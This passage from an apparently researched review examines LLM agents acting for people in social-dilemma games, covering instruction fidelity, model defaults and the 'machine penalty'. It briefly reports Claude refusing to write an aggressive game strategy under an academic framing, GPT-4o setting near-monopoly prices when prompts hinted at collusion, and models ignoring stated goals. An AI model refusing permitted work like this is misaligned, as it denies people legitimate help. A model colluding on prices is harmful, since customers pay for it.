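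Two principals in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could write "defect, I want the 5 points" and "defect, they probably will too and I don't want to end up with nothing". Both agents defect. The first instruction is greedy because the principal wants to exploit a partner who cooperates, and better information about the partner could not change it. The second is cautious, and the principal who wrote it might ask for cooperation if she learned something that made her trust the partner more.

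Telling them apart requires knowing what principals expect the partner to do and how they would respond if they knew. Atella-Suri and Kube measured both in a public-goods game, although their participants played for themselves rather than delegating. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member. Participants first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a schedule of how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three. The researchers later applied one randomly chosen member's schedule in each group, so everyone had a reason to answer both parts seriously. Finally, participants estimated the others' contributions and earned more for accurate estimates.

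None of the 161 people in the main comparison were allowed to use AI. Half knew that nobody in their group could use it, while the others knew that some members might be using it to help them decide.

| Public-goods game | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Free riders, who never contribute | 12% | 13% |
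| Expected contribution by others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| What participants thought others would consider appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |

Contributions fell by 2.14 tokens (22%), but the share of free riders hardly changed, so there is little sign that more people became purely greedy. Caution doesn't explain much of the drop either, since the amount people expected others to contribute fell by only half a token, which was not statistically significant. Even if people had reduced their own contributions by the same amount, that would account for about a quarter of the drop. The schedules also became slightly less responsive to what others gave, which I estimate would remove another 0.3 tokens or so at the contributions people expected.

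More than half of the drop therefore remains unexplained, although some of it may be chance. The averages and their spread imply a 95% range for the drop of roughly 0 to 4.4 tokens. The clearest difference was a 2-token fall in the contribution people thought others would consider appropriate. Perhaps they felt that giving less wouldn't disappoint anyone. If delegating has a similar effect, principals could ask for less cooperation because they think the standard is lower, and researchers who looked only for greed and fear would miss the reason.

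The same participants also played a weakest-link game, which resembles a stag hunt with four players and many levels of effort. Each player has 20 hours and earns 1 coin for every hour kept, plus 1.6 coins for every hour the lowest contributor puts in. This game provides much better evidence for caution. Average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours when others might be using AI, and expected effort fell by almost as much, from 11.38 to 9.41. The researchers had predicted an increase, since a good adviser ought to point out that everyone earns the most when all players contribute all their hours.

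Whether that wariness is justified depends on which model advises the other players. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the weakest-link game, 100 times each. Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full 20 hours in 95 runs, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 20 hours in 11 and zero in 81. If every player chooses between 20 hours and none, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others contribute is above 62.5%. That chance would be 86% if they all followed Gemini at those rates and about 0.1% if they all followed ChatGPT. A principal who doesn't know which model runs the other agents has a sensible reason to play safe.

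An experiment on delegation could use the same measures. Each principal would write an instruction, estimate how often the other agents cooperate, and state what the agent should do if the partner were known to have cooperated. Because researchers can rerun an instruction on a language model as often as they like, they could also tell the agent that the partner has cooperated and see whether it still defects. If the model distinguishes cautious instructions from greedy ones, it should cooperate only when the instruction is cautious.

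Coding the texts by hand would help, but I doubt it would be enough. "Don't let them rip me off" could come from someone who wants to cooperate but fears being exploited, or from someone who would exploit the other player. People may also claim to be cautious when they are greedy, because caution is more respectable. Asking principals how many of the other agents they expect to cooperate provides a check. A principal who writes that the partner can't be trusted, but estimates that 90% of the other agents will cooperate, probably has another reason for defecting. However, people who have just asked for defection may persuade themselves that everyone else did the same. Paying for accurate estimates should reduce that problem.

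Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favor. This could explain high trust combined with low cooperation without ordinary greed, since such a principal might be perfectly fair to a person she met directly. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes something closer to caution. It reports that cooperation fell in an experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) when ChatGPT decided for the partner, and that players expected the AI to be self-serving and became defensive.

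Researchers could also try to change people's beliefs directly. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 as the partner. A chat before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Their game had no fixed end, so even a selfish player had reason to cooperate with a partner who would do the same, and the increase alone doesn't show whether people had defected out of greed or caution. Letting two principals talk before they write instructions for a one-shot game would be more informative. Reassurance should change only the cautious instructions, although a promise might also make a greedy principal feel guilty.

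The trust game may offer the simplest test, because it separates the two motives by role. A trustor who cares only about money should send it only if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount, so her instruction depends heavily on what she believes about the trustee. The trustee decides after the money has arrived, so he has nothing to fear from the trustor. If delegating reduced the amounts sent but not the share returned, caution would be the likelier explanation. If it also made trustees' instructions less generous, distrust of the partner could not explain that change.

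## Do language models play as they were instructed?

Delegation lowered cooperation in Terrucha and Köbis's first results. The cause may have been what people requested or what their agents did with the requests. Telling these apart requires knowing how well language models follow instructions in social dilemmas. Several groups have tested this, though mostly with instructions the researchers wrote themselves.

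Following an instruction can mean doing what it literally says or doing what the principal wanted when she wrote it. Suppose she writes "always cooperate" for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma because she expects her partner to cooperate too, but the partner defects in every round. An agent that follows her instruction literally cooperates ten times and earns her nothing. She would probably prefer an agent that disobeyed her by defecting from round four onward, which would earn her 7 points.

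A researcher can check whether an agent followed its instructions by comparing them with its moves. Checking whether the agent did what the principal wanted also requires evidence from the principal, such as how she plays the same game herself or what she thinks of the agent's moves after seeing them.

### Why one move reveals so little

An agent that cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be following an instruction to always cooperate, to copy the partner or to earn as much as possible. It may also have ignored its instruction.

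An agent told to "maximize my earnings" can follow that instruction by cooperating when the game is repeated. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the instruction means defecting. But over ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant defection against tit for tat earns only 14 points, while playing tit for tat in return earns 30.

It doesn't need much confidence in the partner, either. Against a partner who always defects, tit for tat earns 9 points and constant defection earns 10. Opening with cooperation therefore risks 1 point for a possible gain of 16. If a share q of partners play tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns more on average when

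16q > 1 − q

which holds whenever q is above 1/17, or about 6%. Partners who cooperate no matter what pull the other way, since constant defection earns 50 points against them and tit for tat only 30.

The table shows how many times in ten rounds an obedient agent would cooperate. The figures for "maximize my earnings" are for an agent that knows from the start which partner it faces.

| Instruction | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
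|---|---|---|---|
| "Always cooperate" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Cooperate first, then copy them" | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| "Maximize my earnings" | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| "Always defect" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against tit for tat, the first three instructions produce identical play for nine rounds. Adding a partner who always defects makes it possible to tell all four instructions apart, although some differ by only one move. A real agent also has to learn how its partner plays, so a few early cooperative moves don't prove that it disobeyed.

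Even if an agent played perfectly by this standard, we would know only that it followed the wording of its instructions. A principal who wrote "maximize my earnings" might be unhappy to find that her agent had taken 50 points from someone who never retaliated.

### Characters and attitudes written by researchers

In the tests that follow, researchers wrote the instructions, and the models did not play on anyone's behalf. The tests therefore measure how closely the models followed the wording of their instructions, not how well they understood what a person wanted.

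*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now mainly of historical interest. Prompts gave the model a cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish character, or a neutral description as a control. For example, a selfish character could be a shrewd businessperson who exploits opportunities for profit, and an altruistic one could be a selfless philanthropist. The model then played a dictator game, or a prisoner's dilemma of about six rounds with a scripted partner. Some partners always made the same move, and others copied the model's previous move.

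Altruistic and cooperative agents cooperated most, the control group came next, and selfish and competitive agents cooperated least. The researchers also expected altruistic agents to keep cooperating with partners who exploited them, cooperative agents to play roughly tit for tat, competitive agents to defect, and selfish agents to build up trust and then betray it. The evidence convincingly supported only three of the ten hypotheses based on these expectations. GPT-3.5 therefore got the broad order of the characters right, but there is much less evidence that it could work out how each should treat different partners.

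Giving a model a character also differs somewhat from giving it an instruction. A model told that it is a shrewd businessperson has to infer what such a person would do, while a principal would more likely tell it what she wants. In the dictator game, every agent, including the philanthropists, was also told that the object was to earn money for itself. An altruistic agent that kept the money might have been obeying that part of the prompt.

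Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, and each model wrote 25 of each kind for every style of prompt. GPT-4o turned the strategies into computer programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A person can read and test a strategy like this before relying on it, which is much harder when a model decides each move as it comes.

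With the plainest style of prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent. Its cooperative strategies cooperated in almost every round with each other, but in only 37% of rounds against aggressive ones. The neutral strategies were similar, at 99% and 42%. Both types tended to open with cooperation and then play something like tit for tat. Asking either model for a neutral strategy therefore had nearly the same effect as asking for conditional cooperation.

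The aggressive strategies followed the instruction, but they would often have disappointed a person who wanted points. Against neutral opponents, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.26 points per round, while its neutral ones averaged 2.99. Against aggressive opponents, the aggressive strategies did better, averaging 1.81 points to the neutral ones' 1.55. At these rates, asking for aggression earns more points only if at least about three quarters of the opponents are aggressive too.

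Having the model revise its strategy could also weaken the effect of a request. In another condition, GPT-4o criticized its own strategy and then rewrote it. Before this revision, aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. Afterwards, the aggressive strategies earned 2.57 and the cooperative ones 2.53. These higher, more equal payoffs suggest that the revised strategies cooperated more, even though the request for aggression had not changed.

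Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when one of the prompts described the dilemma as a choice between sharing and hiding findings in an academic collaboration. Willis and colleagues moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. A guardrail can therefore block a request in one experiment and allow the same request in another because the story around the game is different.

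### Cooperating after being told to be selfish

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A selfish second player should defect after either move, because defecting always earns more. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play this game 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs. Each time, the model gave a move for three situations: as the first player, as the second player after cooperation, and as the second player after defection.

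The table shows how often each kind of player cooperated. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. Lu and colleagues reused its instructions and then reworded them for a language model.

| Player and instructions | As first player | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, instructions written for people | 95% | 95% | 95% |
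| GPT-4o, reworded instructions | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, told to be purely self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| o3-mini, reworded instructions | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on how often GPT-4o cooperated as the first player or after the other player cooperated, but its cooperation after the other player defected fell from 95% to 2%. Lu and colleagues describe the results as robust to the change of prompt, but only the first two measures support this. The third would suggest that GPT-4o lets others exploit it under the original prompt but not under the reworded one.

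The selfish instruction was to earn as many points as possible for itself. Given this instruction, GPT-4o cooperated less often as the first player. As the second player, it cooperated almost every time after the other player cooperated, and every time when the payoffs were 90 points for defecting and 45 for cooperating. After the other player defected, it cooperated in 34% of cases, far more often than with the ordinary reworded instructions. In both situations, cooperating earned it fewer points than defecting would have. The reworded instructions already included deciding by what would maximize its points, so two similar instructions produced noticeably different play.

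This failure contrasts with the cheating experiments, in which the older GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating on die rolls. Those requests only required it to report a 6 every time. A selfish player in the sequential game has to compare payoffs, and GPT-4o had to reply in no more than 20 characters, without writing out any reasoning first. That may explain why o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, did so much better. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, also defected almost every time.

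Vague moral language caused a different problem. A further instruction to GPT-4o was to balance its own points against what would happen if the other player acted the same way. According to Lu and colleagues, a player who reasons like this should accept any offer in the ultimatum game. Accepting the most unequal offer gave the responder 15 points, and refusing it gave 10. GPT-4o never accepted that offer under the moral instruction, although it had accepted it 54% of the time without one. It apparently treated "moral" as a reason to reject unfairness, as many people might, although this was not part of the instruction.

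Training worked better than prompting for some moves. Lu and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of selfish play, and the agent never cooperated as the second player. As the first player it always cooperated, even though defecting was the better choice given its own estimates of what partners would do. The researchers suspect that cooperation was the right opening move in too many of the examples, which suggests that training on examples can teach an agent a habit instead of the intended goal.

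They also had agents set prices for two competing sellers. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, who both earn more if they keep prices high, but their cooperation harms customers. When the prompt stressed competition, ordinary GPT-4o still charged somewhat more than the competitive price, while the agent trained on selfish play charged that price. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly. Ordinary GPT-4o therefore responded most to the change in instructions, but it did not fully follow the instruction to compete.

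### What the model brings to the game

Instructions rarely cover everything, and the model's default behaviour fills in the rest. These defaults have changed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to cooperate when nobody told them how to play, whereas the recent models in *CoopEval* consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. The instruction "Do what seems best" could therefore have led an agent to cooperate in 2024 and to defect in 2026, even if principals wanted the same thing.

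The language of the prompt can matter too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents with cooperative or selfish personalities played a ten-round public-goods game in English or Vietnamese. In each round, an agent could put 10 units or nothing into the pool. A contribution returned between 3.67 and 9.67 units to the agent that made it, depending on the multiplier, so keeping the money always earned more in that round.

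Agents with selfish personalities contributed between 0% and 2% of the time in both English and Vietnamese, whether they ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. With cooperative personalities, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English than in Vietnamese. The difference between languages was moderate for Claude and almost zero for Mistral. Each condition had about six to ten runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

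An instruction to be selfish may work more consistently across languages because it determines nearly every decision in this game. A cooperative agent still has to decide what to do once another agent stops contributing, and the model may make that decision differently in English and Vietnamese. The translated words may also have been weaker. In either case, researchers comparing principals in two countries could mistake a difference between prompts for a cultural difference.

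#### A stated goal in the collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested newer models with the six-player rules of the Brussels delegation experiment, in which each agent starts with 40 units and a fair share of the target is 20. The study varied the risk that agents would lose their remaining units if the group missed the target, from zero to certainty. At zero risk, missing the target has no consequences, so contributing makes an agent poorer and helps nobody.

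Four of the five models nevertheless paid at zero risk. The basic prompt said that the group "must" reach its target and never told the agents what to aim for, so the researchers tried neutral wording. This made little difference. They then added to the neutral wording that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average total payment per agent when all six agents ran on the same model.

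| Model | No goal, zero risk | Own cash only, zero risk | Own cash only, 10% risk | Own cash only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, the added sentence nearly eliminated payments by Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's. Grok still gave away almost everything it had. No attitude to risk or concern for the group could justify that, so Grok clearly failed to follow the instruction.

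The results at 10% risk are harder to judge. Claude and Gemini paid their full fair share of 20 units, which left them with at most 20. An agent that pays nothing can expect at least 36 units whatever the others do, because it has a 90% chance of keeping all 40 even if the group fails. But an instruction to care only about cash doesn't specify how much risk to take, and a very cautious principal might prefer a certain 20 units to a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. Claude and Gemini may have disobeyed, or they may have resolved the ambiguity in a way that few principals would choose.

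In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments stayed the same. The test used the basic prompt, which set no goal, so the models weren't disobeying instructions. But the mismatch does mean that quizzing a model about the payoffs, as experimenters do with human participants, won't show whether it will act on its answers.

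Grok's play also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the basic prompt, it paid 35.1 units on average across low and high risk. The researchers then reworded the prompt in ways that kept every rule, and one version lowered the average to 20.6. Telling Grok to care only about its own cash had a much smaller effect than that rewording.

These agents were not reliably more precise than the ones people had programmed with forms. With the basic prompt, Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some errors may have come from faulty addition, but Qwen skipped the last contribution just as often when the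 group needed it as when it didn't.

More capable reasoning may not lead to more cooperation either. Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models can free-ride more in public-goods games. Whether free-riding follows the principal's instructions depends on whether she asked for cooperation or money, so a model's cooperation rate alone can't measure its fidelity. Their own experiment tested only one phrasing of the selfish goal and no instruction to favor the group, so it doesn't show whether the models responded to the selfishness of the goal or merely to having one.

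### Written instructions compared with past choices

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment came closer to measuring how closely agents did what their principals wanted, because it compared the agents' choices with their principals' own. It had no other player to trust or exploit, so it concerns how well people convey a preference rather than whether they convey a generous one.

Agents given 13 of the principal's past choices matched 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for agents given a written instruction. The difference is less than half a decision per person over 13 lotteries, but it is statistically clear. Agents given only two past choices did as well as those given the written instruction when the choices came from the more difficult questions, but matched only 68% when they came from easy ones.

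Results varied widely between people around the average. Past choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and the written instruction for 28%, while the two did equally well for the rest. Participants were also bad at predicting which would work better for them. When they had to choose one to guide an agent, 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the better one, not significantly more than chance.

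Agents matched people less well when the people's choices departed from the standard theory of rational risk-taking. Such a person might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four. Ellis and Huang counted up to four patterns of this kind per participant. Each additional pattern lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for agents given written instructions and by 2.6 points for agents given past choices. Among people who showed none of the patterns, the two methods did about equally well. The drop may be larger for written instructions because complicated preferences are harder to put into words.

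If that also holds in social dilemmas, agents' errors in following instructions won't affect everyone equally. A free rider in a public-goods game can write "give nothing", which is unambiguous. A conditional cooperator has to explain how much to give for each amount others contribute, what to do in the first round and how long to forgive a lapse. Conditional cooperators were a large majority in Atella-Suri and Kube's public-goods game. Agents could misrepresent them more often than they misrepresent free riders, but no experiment has tested this.

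Better-written instructions solved much of the problem with lotteries, but the improvement depended on which model wrote them. The instructions that Claude wrote from people's past choices worked better than people's own. Those that GPT-5.4 wrote in the same way did no better than people's own, matching 71% of choices. When GPT-5.4 read Claude's instructions instead, it matched 74%. Machine fluency, the skill at instructing that Imas and colleagues studied in people, evidently varies between models too.

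Past choices and written instructions sometimes pointed to different lotteries. With Claude, this happened on 25% of questions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one source was right in each conflict, and the overall gap in accuracy implies that past choices were right about 57% of the time. Yet when Claude had both sources, it followed the instruction 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

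For lotteries, following the instruction over a person's past choices looks like a small mistake, because the researchers judged agents by what people went on to choose. In a repeated social dilemma, it might be exactly what the person wants. Someone who defected out of anger in earlier games may regret it and write "keep cooperating even if they slip up once". An agent that learned from her record would repeat the behavior she is trying to avoid, but the usual comparison with direct play would score it as more faithful than an agent that followed her instruction.

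## How other players treat someone's agent, and what that does to instructions

An agent can cooperate as its principal asked and still earn her nothing if the other player defects. The value of a cooperative instruction therefore depends on how other people treat the agent. People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person, which psychologists call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

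Exploiting a machine that plays for nobody takes money from no other player, but defecting against an agent with a principal leaves a person poorer. Even so, the largest experiment on the question found that people treat such an agent differently from how they would treat its principal.

### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recruited 3,552 people online. Of these, 2,905 played five games in pairs, and the other 647 tried to tell the AI's decisions from people's. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the ultimatum game, a trust game in which the trustor either trusts or doesn't, and a coordination game in which both players gain by choosing the same option.

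In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, and its decision affected what both people earned. In some groups chance determined whether ChatGPT decided, and in others the player could choose to delegate to it. The other player made two decisions in each game, one for when the supported player decided personally and one for when ChatGPT did.

| Opponent's decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
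|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount returned to a trusting partner | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Makes the most common choice in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Most of these differences are modest, but they are probably not due to chance, because nearly 2,000 people made both decisions. Asking people to make the two decisions side by side may have exaggerated the differences by suggesting that the two cases ought to differ.

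People seem to treat agents worse out of both caution and a lack of concern. Caution could explain why people trusted agents less often, but not why they returned 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. In a questionnaire, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when it decided for someone.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues also estimated how much these reactions reduce players' earnings. They compared simulated pairs in which both players behaved as they would toward ChatGPT with pairs in which both behaved as they would toward a person. Average earnings were 6% lower in the ChatGPT pairs, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

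Those figures don't show what a principal loses by sending an agent, because both players in the simulation change their behavior. One can estimate the loss roughly by assuming that the cooperation rates in the table also hold for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Instruction or own move | Points in person | Points through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Defect | 3.24 | 2.96 |

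The penalty takes 0.21 points from a cooperator and 0.28 from a defector, which slightly reduces what a principal gains by asking for defection, from 1.56 points to 1.49. A principal who cares only about points would ask for defection with or without the penalty, but the penalty can change a conditional cooperator's instruction.

In the stag hunt, the penalty can matter even to someone who cares only about points. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner cooperates more than 75% of the time. Dvorak and colleagues found that partners cooperated 76% of the time with a person and 70% with an agent. At those rates, a person should cooperate when she plays herself but tell her agent to play safe. The payoffs are invented, so it is a coincidence that the threshold falls between the two rates, but a drop of six percentage points could change the decision for anyone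 already close to her threshold.

In the trust game, a trustee's instruction to repay trust has no effect until another player trusts the agent. At the rates in the table, the agent would have about a sixth fewer chances to repay trust than the trustee would have in person.

### Telling opponents that the agent follows its principal's wishes

Opponents might treat an agent better if they knew that it reflected the preferences of the person it played for. Dvorak and colleagues tested this by asking participants in half of the groups seven questions before they saw the games. Each question was a choice between two options, such as selfishness and altruism, or fairness and efficiency. For each of the 128 possible sets of answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT to decide as a person with those preferences would. Participants knew that an opponent's agent would follow that opponent's answers.

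Personalizing the agents made almost no difference to how opponents treated them. On an index that combines the decisions in all five games, opponents scored 0.65 toward an ordinary agent and 0.66 toward a personalized one, compared with about 0.7 toward a person. Supported players were also no more likely to delegate to a personalized agent. Participants thought personalization brought the AI's decisions closer to the other person's, but on average they still didn't think the AI represented that person adequately.

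This experiment is a weak test of whether a good instruction can earn better treatment. Opponents made one decision for the case in which ChatGPT played, so they couldn't reward an altruist's agent and punish a selfish person's. They would also learn much less from seven forced choices than from a paragraph in the principal's own words. An opponent who could read "I'll cooperate, and I hope you will too" might respond to it, but only if they believed the agent would obey.

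Players may react to a partner's decision to delegate, as well as to playing with an AI. When chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, the gap on the index between a human and an AI partner was 0.04 (0.69 compared with 0.65). When the partner could choose, it was 0.08 (0.71 compared with 0.63). Players may have rewarded partners who chose to play for themselves as well as penalizing those who delegated. However, the scores for human and AI partners each changed by only 0.02, and Dvorak and colleagues found no significant drop in prosocial behavior toward people who had chosen to delegate.

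### When opponents can't tell

In the remaining groups, supported players could delegate in secret, and opponents made a single decision without knowing who would decide for the other side. Supported players delegated 41% of their decisions. Opponents expected delegation to be common, but the penalty disappeared. They scored 0.71 on the index, slightly higher than the 0.69 they scored toward partners they knew to be human.

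The index rose by about 0.02, although the rise could be due to chance. If opponents had allowed for the likelihood of meeting ChatGPT, it should have dropped by 41% of 0.04, or nearly 0.02. People therefore seem to penalize a partner when they know it is an agent, but not when it only might be one.

In Atella-Suri and Kube's public-goods experiment, by contrast, people contributed less when they knew only that others might be using AI. Group size may explain the difference. If each of the three other members had a 41% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one did would be 79%. The AI also advised people instead of deciding for them, which may raise different worries. But the drop in contributions could be close to zero, so the two experiments may not conflict.

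A principal might decide to hide her use of an agent. That would be easiest in games without conversation, because an agent that chats before it plays gives the other players much more evidence of what it is. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, raters could distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from people's only when they also saw written justifications.

Denying AI use may not help either, judging by *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), though its experiment involved neither a social dilemma nor an agent. Some people had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in pictures, with or without answers from a language model. Another 491 people could then spend part of a 40p endowment to destroy those bonuses. On average, they spent about 7p to destroy 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every picture. They destroyed more when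 people reported never using the model than when the experimenters had observed that they never used it, apparently because they suspected that some of the denials were lies.

### What people consider appropriate for an agent

People may also apply different standards to an agent. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports two experiments in which 2,658 people rated how socially appropriate various actions were. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common rating in their group, so they had to think about what others would consider appropriate.

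The first experiment used a dictator game with £10. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, whether a person made it or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. But whenever the recipient got £7 or less, they rated the model's choice as less appropriate than the same choice by a person. On a four-point scale from −1 to 1, with points 0.67 apart, the gap was largest for giving £4, at 0.21, and was 0.20 for an equal split.

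A person who asks her agent to share money equally is therefore asking for what most people consider right, but they may approve less than if she had shared it herself. If she tells the agent to keep slightly more than half, they are likely to disapprove more than if she had done so herself.

In the second experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They judged rejections by a model acting for someone no more harshly than rejections by a person. So telling a model to "turn down anything unfair" doesn't seem to draw more disapproval than rejecting unfair offers oneself.

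Participants also considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. It is hard to see why anyone should refuse a generous offer because a machine made it. There was no clear difference for stingy offers, which an ordinary fairness norm would give people a reason to reject. Participants didn't have to give up money to act on these judgments, so the ratings may explain part of the machine penalty but don't measure it.

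### The cost of the label in group bargaining

Other players might treat an agent worse because they expect it to play differently from a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), humans made every decision but some were labelled as AI, so differences in how AI actually plays could not explain worse treatment. Players saw the other players' labels but not their own. The analysis included 2,234 participants.

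Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third, and the points lost value as the round went on. Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human in the same groups (£0.73 compared with £0.88).

Players labelled as AI were part of the agreement in 83.5% of rounds, slightly less often than players labelled as human (88.2%). But Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap in points between the two groups to the worse terms that players labelled as AI received in the agreements they did join. The opening offers already differed. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

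There was little evidence that the gap shrank over the ten rounds, even though the "AI" players were actually people and played like people. This suggests that a well-written instruction may not win opponents over quickly. However, players could communicate only through their offers, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that can explain themselves.

The researchers told half of the participants that AI players acted independently, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The gap was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. Knowing that an agent represented a person therefore made little visible difference, though it may have had a modest effect. Godazgar and colleagues also cite bargaining studies in which people may have responded more favorably once they understood that a human would receive the AI's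 earnings.

Participants read that the agents had been trained on human gameplay, which suggests a generic player more than one following somebody's instructions. They might have felt differently about an agent following a named person's written instructions. Dvorak and colleagues' results with personalized agents give little reason to expect a large difference, but opponents did not see an instruction in either experiment.

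The penalty also depended on how many players had the label. It was nearly twice as large in groups with two supposed humans as in groups with two supposed AIs. Groups labelled entirely as AI earned only about 5% less per player than groups labelled entirely as human. Most of the 18% gap therefore looks like money that moved from one kind of player to the other, and the gap would probably shrink a good deal if everybody delegated. Having everybody delegate wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because two wary players who both defect earn less than two who cooperate.

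### Where the penalty disappears

Repeated play and conversation can apparently remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos had some groups play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, while people in another group played it with each other. The all-human group could chat before every round, as could one of the groups that faced the AI. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline significant and no longer statistically clear in the last three of the seven games, so the safest conclusion is that people cooperated no less with the AI.

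People also seem to have used different strategies against the AI than against another person. The researchers estimate that 40% played tit for tat against a person and that nobody did against the AI. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI, at 40%, compared with 15% against a person. These estimates are uncertain because conditional and unconditional cooperators behave identically until the partner defects, which seldom happened.

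Part of the explanation could be that the AI was a good partner. It opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games, rarely defected first, and otherwise played much like tit for tat. Cooperating with such a partner also earned a good score. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, constant cooperation earned 150 points, while constant defection earned 105, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four.

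The chat may therefore have raised cooperation only by convincing people that the AI would cooperate too. The experiment doesn't show that conversation makes people care about a machine. Its AI also wasn't playing on anyone's behalf, so nobody lost money if a participant exploited it. No group of people played each other without chatting, so the 49% cooperation rate with the silent AI could mean that people cooperate less with machines, or it could be how often people cooperate in this game when they can't talk.

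In a repeated game, it is fairly clear that a principal should tell the agent to say it intends to cooperate, cooperate from the first round, and respond if the other player defects. The agent can also give some weight to what the other player says. Participants kept nearly all of their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

### Fair agents and agents that are too nice

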